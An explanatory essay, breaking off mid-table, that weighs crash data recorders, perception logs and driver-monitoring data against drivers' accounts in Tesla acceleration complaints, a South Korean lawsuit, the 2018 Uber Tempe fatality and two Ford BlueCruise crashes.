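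NHTSA's description of the Tesla system shows where this could happen. Two sensors convert the pedal's angle into voltages. Converters in the drive unit turn the voltages into digital values, which go out on the car's internal network. Tesla's log and the EDR both store values from that network, so if a digital value is wrong, both records will be wrong in the same way. Comparing them can therefore test their storage and timing, as it did in the driveway crash, but not the sensors.

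The usual reply is that the pedal has duplicate sensors. Tesla's two sensors have separate power and ground connections, and the second sensor's voltage rises half as steeply as the first's. A separate processor compares them and cuts the motor's torque if they disagree. In a simplified example, a resting pedal produces 1.0 volt on one sensor and 0.5 on the other. A fault that adds 1 volt to both gives 2.0 and 1.5, which breaks the two-to-one ratio, so the processor should detect it. A fault that doubles both gives 2.0 and 1.0, which keeps the ratio and would look like a real press. Duplicate sensors therefore protect well against a fault in one sensor, but less well against a fault in something they share.

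Belt looked for such a shared part. In 2018 he proposed that the pedal sensors and the motor speed sensor ran off the same 5-volt supply, so a fault in one could corrupt the other. NHTSA replied that Tesla's circuit information showed two separate regulators. It also pointed out that he had reconstructed the log from a telephone call in which a Tesla engineer described the data to a driver, who then described it to Belt. His plot showed the pedal signal as a square wave, which he thought no foot could produce. NHTSA answered that a log with one pedal reading per second can't record a square wave. This is a good reason to distrust the plot, but such a log couldn't rule out a sudden electrical jump either.

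In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Unintended Acceleration*, Belt (2023) returned to the question by examining the circuit board. He describes a single regulator chip that supplies both the pedal sensors and the sensor that tracks the motor's rotation. That may not contradict Tesla, since one chip can contain several regulators, but the two circuits would share a part. NHTSA (2023) opened a review of his petition in June 2023, covering an estimated 1.8 million cars, and EVXL reported in March 2026 that it was still unresolved. The opening document lists no complaints, crashes or injuries in the agency's own count, so the petition began with a theory about a circuit rather than a set of crashes.

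The objection is much harder to sustain because the Teslas' brake pedal works through a hydraulic system independent of the motor controls. A false accelerator signal would not disable the brakes or erase the brake reading. If drivers had been pressing the brake for several seconds, as some believe they were, most logs should show both signals at once, as the Lexus EDR did. Instead, the logs show no braking in 90 percent of the Tesla crashes. For the drivers' account to be true, a second fault would have to hide the braking or disable the brakes at the same moment, and NHTSA found that nobody had identified a single fault that could cause both problems.

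This reply has two limits. First, many of the crashes took less than two seconds from surge to impact, and a driver surprised by a real fault might not reach the brake in that time. The absence of braking is therefore strong evidence against a driver who claims to have braked throughout, but weaker evidence against one who says only that the car shot forward. Second, NHTSA calculated that 19 to 38 pounds of force on the brake pedal should hold the car still whatever the accelerator input, but this assumes the software has already limited the motor's torque.

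**Physical evidence** from one Tesla in the group suggests that the driver was pressing the accelerator, regardless of what the pedal signal recorded. The car's accelerator sensor was damaged, and NHTSA judged that the force of the driver's foot had probably broken it in the crash. The electronics detected the damage and cut the torque within 0.04 seconds, so the protection worked against at least one real fault. But this was a single crash. Repair histories for 204 of the vehicles showed only one other fault in the pedal, motor or brake systems, in a car that lost power. Lasting defects are therefore an unlikely cause, though a brief electrical disturbance might leave nothing for a mechanic to find.

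The data on where the crashes happened also doesn't depend on the cars' electronics, because it comes from the drivers' own complaints. A random electronic fault should sometimes occur on a highway. Only four of the 217 crashes happened in highway traffic, and NHTSA found that none of those four involved unintended acceleration. A critic could argue that the fault occurs only at low speed with the wheel turned, but would still have to explain why it occurs just when drivers are about to brake.

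**Pedal cameras** would settle most of these disputes. A camera in the footwell, with its own power and storage, films the foot independently of the car's sensors. It still couldn't measure how hard the driver was pressing, and an analyst would have to match its clock to the car's. It also wouldn't help if a trapped pedal stayed down out of view. In 2024, Tesla recalled 3,878 Cybertrucks because a pad on the accelerator could come loose and jam the pedal against the trim. In such a car, the driver would be right to report lifting the foot even though the log correctly recorded a pressed accelerator.

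### The Gangneung lawsuit

A family in South Korea raised the objection in court and tested it on the road. In December 2022, a woman was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyun, through the city of Gangneung in a SsangYong Tivoli Air when it hit a small car ahead. The Tivoli then sped on for about 30 seconds, making a loud noise, crossed four intersections, struck a kerb and fell into an underpass. The boy died and his grandmother was seriously injured.

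The EDR recorded the accelerator at 100 percent for the last five seconds. The family sued the manufacturer, now called KG Mobility, for 920 million won. They argued that a software defect in the engine's control unit had caused the acceleration, that the automatic emergency braking had also failed, and that nobody could confuse two pedals for half a minute. The last argument has some force, because this driver had plenty of time to notice a mistake and the drivers in most of the Tesla crashes had none. But panic can keep a person pressing the same pedal. The EDR can't settle the question because it covered only the last sixth of the episode.

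In April 2024, the parties had a car of the same model driven on a road in Gangneung with the accelerator fully pressed. If the EDR's pedal reading was correct, the test car should have gained speed as the crashed car had. The family's lawyer said the test car's speed changed much more than the EDR had recorded, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern*. He took this as a sign that the driver had not fully pressed the pedal. KG Mobility publicly disputed the results, as Daum's *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test* reported.

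The court heard evidence about the EDR's reliability and the dashcam's video and sound, as well as testimony from an expert in control-unit software. In May 2025, it ruled for the manufacturer and found that the grandmother had probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The boy's father said immediately after the ruling that he would appeal, according to the Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea*.

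Yeom Geonwoong, a professor of police administration, explained the court's reasoning in The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause*. The court considered the 8 to 14 km/h difference between the test and EDR speeds insignificant, and the first collision could have reduced the crashed car's performance. The difference is small relative to the recorded speed of 116 km/h, but it could be a large share of the speed the car gained in five seconds, which was the basis of the family's argument. The collision damage is a better answer to that argument because it explains why a car with its accelerator fully pressed might gain less speed than an undamaged one.

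Other Korean courts have also accepted recorder data over a driver's account. After a car killed nine people near Seoul City Hall in July 2024, its 68-year-old driver said that the brake pedal had gone hard. According to a presentation by Jongsoon Lim, forensic examiners found no mechanical defect, and the EDR showed no braking for about five seconds while the driver repeatedly pressed and released the accelerator. A driver might do this if he mistook the accelerator for a failing brake and pumped it. The courts rejected his claim of a defect, and the Supreme Court upheld a five-year prison sentence, according to KLawGuru's *Supreme Court Upholds 5 Year Prison Term in Seoul City Hall Station* (2025).

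Courts have acquitted some drivers. The Asia Business Daily's *Grandmother Who Lost Grandchild in 'Sudden Acceleration Accident'* reported that the Gangneung family's lawyer cited acquittals in 2023 to argue that courts were losing confidence in EDRs. An appeal court in Daejeon has reversed one acquittal of this kind and blamed the driver. An acquittal wouldn't establish a defect anyway, because a criminal court only has to doubt the driver's guilt. In a civil suit like the Gangneung family's, doubt favors the manufacturer, since the family has to prove that the car was defective. Yeom wants South Korea to change its product liability law so that the manufacturer, which knows the car best, has to establish the cause.

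## The Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators had much fuller records than the court in the Gangneung case, which had five seconds of recorder data on an episode that lasted about 30. The car had logged what its software perceived, and cameras had filmed the road and the cabin. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was unhurt and spoke to an emergency dispatcher, the police and the NTSB.

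Uber designed the system to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes it as intended for Level 4. But the system was still under development, so Vasquez had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. The system had been driving continuously for 19 minutes when it approached the crash site at about 45 mph, the speed limit.

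### What the software detected

The car scanned for obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the agency's evidence file on the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's speed |
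|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 45 mph |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 45 mph |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 45 mph |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | 45 mph |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 45 mph |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 45 mph |
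| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 44 mph |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course | 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course | 40 mph |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each change of label made its predictions worse. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

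Those positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road. The human-factors expert Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, puts her average walking speed at about 6.3 feet per second. At that speed, she moved about 16 feet sideways between when the lidar first detected her and when the software first labeled her a "bicycle", but the software kept no continuous track of her movement.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 g (7 m/s²) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed any braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard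 and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so at 0.2 seconds the car sounded an alert and the software planned a gradual slowdown.

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about a foot from Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The log doesn't establish whether the planned slowdown had started by then, because of a communication delay in the system.

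The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. Under Uber's limits, the software needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking immediately would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have reduced the impact speed, perhaps enough to improve Herzberg's chances of survival.

An ordinary EDR would have recorded none of this. It would have shown the car slowing from 45 to 39 mph before the impact, and a reader might have concluded that the system had begun to brake for Herzberg. Uber's log shows that the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next intersection. An EDR might also have saved nothing, because no airbag fired and the car lost only about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after impact, well short of the federal trigger for saving data.

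Some of the Volvo's factory-fitted modules saved 8 to 15 seconds of data. The NTSB compared this data with Uber's log and found that the two matched on the car's motion. The factory modules did not record the software's labels, so investigators relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit was also a member of the group that worked on the automation evidence. Uber is unlikely to have altered the labels in its own favour, because they reflect so badly on its software.

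A perception log shows the software's outputs, but not always the reasons for them. The NTSB says the system failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which its design did not allow for. The design rules the NTSB describes explain why the software would not predict that a pedestrian would cross there, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

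Uber also used the saved sensor data to rerun the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, using software it had revised after learning how the old version failed, so the result is better evidence of what went wrong in this crash than of how the new version would handle others.

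### What the operator said

Vasquez told the emergency dispatcher that a bicyclist had "shot out in the street", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). She later told a police officer that she saw Herzberg only "right at impact". Both statements plausibly describe what she experienced. The cabin video shows her looking up about a second before the collision, and a person already in the road seems to appear suddenly to someone who looks up that late. The log shows, however, that Herzberg had been in the roadway for at least 5.6 seconds.

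Vasquez's account to the NTSB of her phones and her attention is harder to reconcile with the records. She said she had put her own phone in her purse before the drive and that her Uber-issued phone was on the passenger seat. She also said that just before the crash she was using Uber's dashboard tablet, which was for reporting problems with the system. The cabin video shows her taking a phone from a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. The tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records that police obtained from streaming companies show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

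NTSB staff measured the operator's glances from the cabin video, whereas a production driver monitoring system would have logged an estimate of her gaze automatically. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and the final look began about 6 seconds before impact.

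The police also analysed the video, and their figures differ slightly from the NTSB's. A news story reposted by the AI Incident Database reports that they counted 204 downward looks in nine video segments, covering 3.67 of 11.8 miles. That is 31 percent of the distance, close to the share of time the NTSB found she spent looking down. Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, writes that according to the police report she looked down until half a second before the crash. The NTSB's figure is about a second. Two teams can easily differ by half a second over when a glance ends, and either figure left her too little time to stop.

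None of these records shows what was on the screen Vasquez was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. Green reports that Vasquez said she was only listening to the show and was watching a second phone for Slack messages from Uber's managers. The streaming records can't refute this, since they establish only that the show was playing. But her account conflicts with her statement to the NTSB that the work phone was on the passenger seat, and with her reported statement that the phones weren't in use. The police also found that her eyes went to the same spot near her right knee each time.

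She deserves less blame if she was reading a manager's Slack message than if she was watching television. The difference matters much less for the cause of the crash, since she wasn't watching the road in either case.

Her statement about the tablet may have been a lie, but operators could also honestly misjudge how often they looked away. Adam Caplinger, who tested Uber's cars in Pittsburgh, reported himself to managers for taking a photo at a red light. They showed him cabin footage of himself still typing on his phone after the car had started moving, which he did not remember. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he told Wired.

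### Why the footage was darker than the street

Tempe police released the forward and cabin footage on March 21, three days after the crash (Kopytoff, 2018, *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian's Final Moments*). In the forward video, Herzberg emerges from near-total darkness about two seconds before the car hits her. Based on the video, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, cautiously suggested that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. Moir did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

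Moir's judgement was reasonable if the video showed what a driver would have seen. The car covered about 125 feet in two seconds and needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking, so a driver would have had less than a second to notice Herzberg, recognise the danger and reach the brake.

NTSB investigators visited the street at the same time of night and found visibility "considerably greater" than the video suggests. The agency attributed the difference to the night-time conditions and the camera's resolution and lens quality.

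Exposure and dynamic range can also make night footage too dark. A camera recording 30 frames per second can collect light for at most a thirtieth of a second per frame. Its dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light it can record in one frame. If that ratio is 1,000 to 1, and the camera sets its exposure so that the brightest patch of headlit road, at 1,000 units, is just within range, the dimmest light it can record is 1 unit. A dark coat that reflects half a unit would look as black as the background. A longer exposure might reveal the coat, but would blur anything moving and turn the lit road white. Video compression can then merge the dark tones that the camera did record.

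A driver's eyes adapt to the dark over several minutes and adjust again as the driver moves between bright and dim areas, so the driver may see a figure where the camera recorded none. This would fit the footage, in which Herzberg's white shoes appear first, then the bicycle's wheel rims, and her dark coat is not among the first things visible. The system's forward camera also shows her only from about two seconds before impact, but this doesn't independently confirm that a driver couldn't have seen her sooner, because two cameras can share the same weakness. Footage can also mislead in the other direction, because a very sensitive camera can make a street look brighter than it was.

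Police tested visibility on March 22, at about the same hour as the crash and under the same lighting. An officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely path while another drove the crashed Volvo toward the officer at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. That distance is a best case, because the driver was moving slowly and knew there was someone to look for. Green calls the tests misguided and objects that the police analysis relied on data from conventional drivers, who react faster than people supervising automation.

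The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, even over a distance much shorter than 637 feet. Uber's log gave the positions of the car and Herzberg, so investigators could check that nothing blocked the view between them. They assumed that a driver might miss her while the car was still in a curve, so they counted only from the start of the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. They calculated that the driver could then wait up to 1.9 seconds before braking fully and still stop in time.

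That estimate looks cautious. It appears to subtract the roughly two seconds the car needs to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car travels less far in the same time than one at full speed. With a stopping distance of 70 feet, the driver had 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to spare. An alert driver could very probably have stopped, or at least hit Herzberg much more slowly.

After reviewing the case, Sheila Polk (2019), the attorney for Arizona's Yavapai County, wrote that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred". She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. The analyst would have to calibrate the video against the real scene and guard against hindsight bias when judging the replayed crash.

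### Causes that no recorder captured

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

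Investigators needed interviews, company records, laboratory tests and state policies to establish these factors. Several of Uber's decisions had removed protection that might have prevented the crash:

- Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second person, who noted problems while the first watched the road. Uber then cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. It said the new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person.
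- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Five days before the crash, a manager in its self-driving truck division, Robbie Miller, emailed executives to urge them to put the second operator back, Wired reported.

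Uber's cabin cameras filmed its operators, so managers could have seen them using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. But it rarely checked the footage, usually after someone had reported a violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The recordings could show that she looked down for 26.5 seconds, but investigators needed interviews and company records to learn how rarely Uber checked the footage.

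Complacency is also an inference, since no sensor measured it. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and research in aviation and industry has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. The same footage would fit an operator who had never taken the job seriously, although Uber had given her a performance award for late 2017.

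Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by accepting that people are very bad at monitoring automation and then naming the monitor's failure as the probable cause. His criticism is partly right, because if Uber could predict that a lone operator would stop watching, its decision to rely on one is at least as good a candidate for the main cause. But playing a television show throughout a shift's drive is more than a gradual loss of vigilance, and Vasquez knew that Uber banned phone use. The recordings show that both she and the software failed, but how much weight to give Uber's decisions is a matter of judgement, which more data from the car would not settle.

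### The criminal case

In a report released in June 2018, police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Polk had taken over the charging decision because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case to the Maricopa County prosecutors.

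Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, a charge also recorded in TechYes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea ended the case without a trial, so no jury weighed her claim that she was only listening to the show or decided how visible Herzberg would have been to someone watching the road.

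## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Investigators could compare the drivers' accounts of their attention with gaze logs, which the Tempe test car had lacked.

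### San Antonio: what people remembered

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, the first Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit is 70 mph, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. The driver told a police officer that BlueCruise was engaged and that he was following directions to a charging station. He believed a vehicle had been stopped in the lane but hadn't seen it clearly. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he said, according to the NTSB.

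Two weeks later he told Ford's staff that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He said he hadn't used his phone and didn't remember any tail lights on the Honda or alerts from his own car. He admitted he might have glanced at the centre screen, which was showing the directions. The only account of this conversation is Ford's notes, and Ford had a stake in what he said.

The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. The motorist who had swerved around the Honda gave 5 seconds as her shortest estimate of the time between her lane change and the crash. Even then, the Ford wouldn't have been right behind her, so the NTSB could rule out that her car had blocked his view of the Honda.

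She and the Ford driver both said the Honda's tail or hazard lights were not on, and both were probably wrong. The NTSB's preliminary account repeated her report, but police body cameras filmed the tail lights lit and a hazard light flashing after the crash. Because lights can come on during or after a crash, investigators also sent the bulbs to a laboratory. One filament had stretched, which happens when a bulb is lit and hot at the moment of a violent jolt, so either a brake light or a parking light was on at impact. It is less certain that the hazard lights were already flashing.

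### The last five seconds of gaze

The car's driver monitoring system (DMS) logged six glances in the last 5 seconds. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Length | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 548 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 394 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 351 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
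| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 131 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft |

He looked at the road for a total of 1.0 second. One passage of the NTSB's report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single look. The six glances add up to 5 seconds only if the total is 1.0 second. The system samples gaze five times a second, so the length of each glance could be off by about 0.2 seconds, and the last glance is a single sample.

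The driver's first look at the road came early enough that braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. If he had recognised the danger by the end of that look, 351 feet from the Honda, and reacted in 1.5 seconds, he would have started braking with about 186 feet left. That is roughly the distance a car needs to stop from that speed when braking at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typical for such a vehicle. If he had taken 2 seconds to react, he would have hit the Honda at about 40 mph. The NTSB cites a study by Doecke and colleagues in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in rear-end collisions was about 76 percent at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

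But 0.4 seconds is very little time to notice that a car ahead isn't moving, especially on a quiet highway where nobody expects a stopped car. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that the NTSB also cites, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one. He could easily have looked straight at the Honda and not registered it.

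The only photograph of the driver is a poor check on the gaze log. Two seconds before impact, the log records him looking at the centre screen, but the photograph shows him facing forward with his head turned slightly to the right. Both can be correct, since people often move their eyes without moving their heads.

### How investigators got from two alerts to 14 to 20 seconds

Ford's telematics data, which start earlier than the gaze log, recorded alerts to the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each with a chime and a visual warning. He did not remember any alerts. At the second alert, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in clear view.

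Investigators knew Ford's rules for issuing these alerts, so they could infer the minimum time the driver had been looking away. The system gives its first alert after the driver has looked away continuously for 5 seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, that alert is visual only, and a chime follows 3 seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. A chime therefore means the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds, or at least 8 if he was looking at the instruments. The telematics entry doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

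The NTSB added these times to the 4 seconds of looking away in the gaze log:

- at the low end, 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 seconds;
- at the high end, 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 seconds.

It concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The addition is correct, but the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds. The look that set off the first alert must have begun 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so only its last second falls within the final 30. Counting only the time logged within those 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds. The real figure may still be 14 or more, because he could have kept looking away after either alert. If he was looking at the centre screen each time, as he was later, the 5-second threshold applies and the lower end of each range is more likely.

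Even 10 seconds is a third of the last 30 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the driver's statement that he was "definitely paying attention", though he may have believed it.

### Why the car classed him as attentive

The same DMS module classified the driver as attentive and not distracted for the whole 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert in that time.

The gaze entries in the log are close to measurements, while the "attentive" classification depends on Ford's definition of distraction. The software estimates from camera images which part of the car the driver's eyes point at, then applies the definition to those estimates. Ford counts a driver as distracted only after more than 5 seconds of continuous looking away, and in most situations a forward look of just 0.2 seconds restarts the clock. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance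 up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without an alert. The San Antonio driver's longest look away in the log was 1.6 seconds, so the software applied its rule correctly. The confidence score measures the software's certainty about the classification, not whether the definition is a good one.

The gaze entries contradict the driver's account, but a reader who saw only the classification from the same module would think the car's data confirmed it.

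A stricter definition could have produced a different result from the same eye movements. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) expects a warning after the driver has looked away continuously for 3 seconds. It also expects systems to detect repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, a count that resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. Under the 3-second rule, the San Antonio driver's second alert would have come at least 2 seconds earlier, when the Honda was nearly 1,100 feet away. He may also have reached the 10-second total before the crash.

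### What the missing San Antonio data would have shown

Investigators had no direct record of what the car detected, because the BlueCruise module held no data and the continuous telematics ended 5 minutes and 30 seconds before impact. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost the electrical power it needed to store data. The NTSB noted that the Ford's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so the car still had power. This weakens Ford's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one module could lose power briefly while the lights kept working.

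Two other modules recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. The NTSB took this to mean that the system had not detected a hazard. But the sensors might have missed the Honda altogether or detected it without enough confidence to brake. In the Philadelphia crash, where the BlueCruise module did save data, the sensors made a detection but without enough confidence to brake. The missing file would have shown which happened in San Antonio.

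Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it doesn't slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. At 74.7 mph, the cruise control would therefore have kept its speed even if the sensors had identified the Honda perfectly. Investigators learned about this limit from Ford, not from a log. Ford told them it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors misidentify as cars. The owner's manual doesn't mention the limit.

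Some of the driver's account also can't be checked. Police footage showed him with a second phone, which used a Google-owned internet calling service, and Google had provided no records by the time the NTSB finished its report. His statement that he was looking at directions is fairly credible, because admitting it didn't help him.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the Ford's driver was distracted, likely by the navigation system, and failed to respond to the Honda. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also found that the crash occurred partly because the Ford's systems could not detect and respond to the Honda, and partly because the Honda was in a travel lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

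Overreliance is the part of this finding that depends most on inference, because the NTSB never interviewed the driver. It inferred overreliance from his glances, the earlier alerts and signs that he knew the system well. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and discussed BlueCruise knowledgeably with Ford. The inference is reasonable because, although drivers also look at maps in cars without automation, few people could look away for 4 seconds out of 5 while steering by hand at 75 mph.

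### Philadelphia: how fast the car was going

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Figures for the Mach-E's speed, from both people and devices, differed widely.

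| Source | Speed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ford driver, to state police | No more than 64 mph | Not stated |
| Witness | About 80 mph | As she joined the highway, about 3.4 miles before the crash |
| Telematics | 77 to 78 mph | 1 min 53 s to 1 min 26 s before impact |
| Telematics | 71 mph | 26 and 23 s before impact |
| Airbag module | 72.4 mph | Impact |
| Automatic emergency call | 64 mph | Probably just after impact |

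The witness's speed estimate was probably about right. It was 8 mph higher than the Ford's speed at the crash, but the Ford had passed her more than two and a half minutes earlier. The nearest telematics readings, from less than a minute after it passed her, are within 3 mph of her estimate. The driver's estimate was at least 8 mph too low at impact and even less accurate for earlier in the trip.

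Ford's 911 Assist system calls the emergency services after a crash. According to Ford, its recorded message would have given the speed as 64 mph. This matches the driver's figure but doesn't support her account, and the match may well be a coincidence. The NTSB suggests that the car may have captured this speed shortly after the collision. Data from the BlueCruise module support that explanation, because they show that the car had slowed to 68.5 mph within 0.2 seconds of impact.

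One NTSB finding about speed depends on which speed limit the car's camera read, and the car doesn't record that. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows posted limits and lets the driver choose a tolerance of up to 20 mph. The NTSB concluded from the car's speed of 72 mph that this feature was off, since it would have allowed at most 65 mph under a 45 mph limit. That assumes the camera read the 45 mph signs, which take priority over the car's stored map. The map gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75. Telematics data give the conclusion some support, since they put the car at 78 mph in hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. That is above both maximums, although the driver could have been pressing the accelerator.

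### Eyes forward, with something in her hand

The driver monitoring system recorded the Philadelphia driver as looking at the front windshield for the entire 5 seconds before impact, and classed her as attentive with high confidence. From this log alone, a reader would conclude that she was watching the road when she hit two stopped cars.

The module's only photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, suggests an explanation. It shows the driver sitting upright with both eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel. Her left hand holds a dark object with a straight bottom and curved edges, and her thumb is wrapped around the side facing her. Most of the object is outside the picture. The NTSB thought it resembled a phone and judged that it was at the top of the wheel.

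Her phone records neither confirm nor rule this out. They show a 5-second outgoing call about 9 minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time of the crash. They don't cover apps or anything else on the screen. The NTSB couldn't obtain the phone, and state police couldn't download its data.

She had also been drinking, which could explain her failure to react even if she wasn't using a phone. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so investigators divided by 1.2 to get 0.105. They then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour, and estimated that her level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A second laboratory found only 0.078, which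 could have misled a reader into thinking she was within the legal standard. But nobody had documented when that sample was taken, and a blood test result, like a vehicle log, is of little use without a time.

### Testing whether a phone could fool the monitor

In November 2024, NTSB investigators went to a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to test whether the driver monitoring system would log a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. They used another 2022 Mach-E, which stayed parked while Ford simulated an active monitoring system and displayed its output live.

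Investigators first adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. They then positioned a stand-in driver so that his face, shoulders and hands matched the crash driver's, and had him hold a phone with only its bottom edge in view. He looked at the phone and at markers around the lower edge of the windshield. After each look, they noted which zone the system had logged.

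| Where he looked | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
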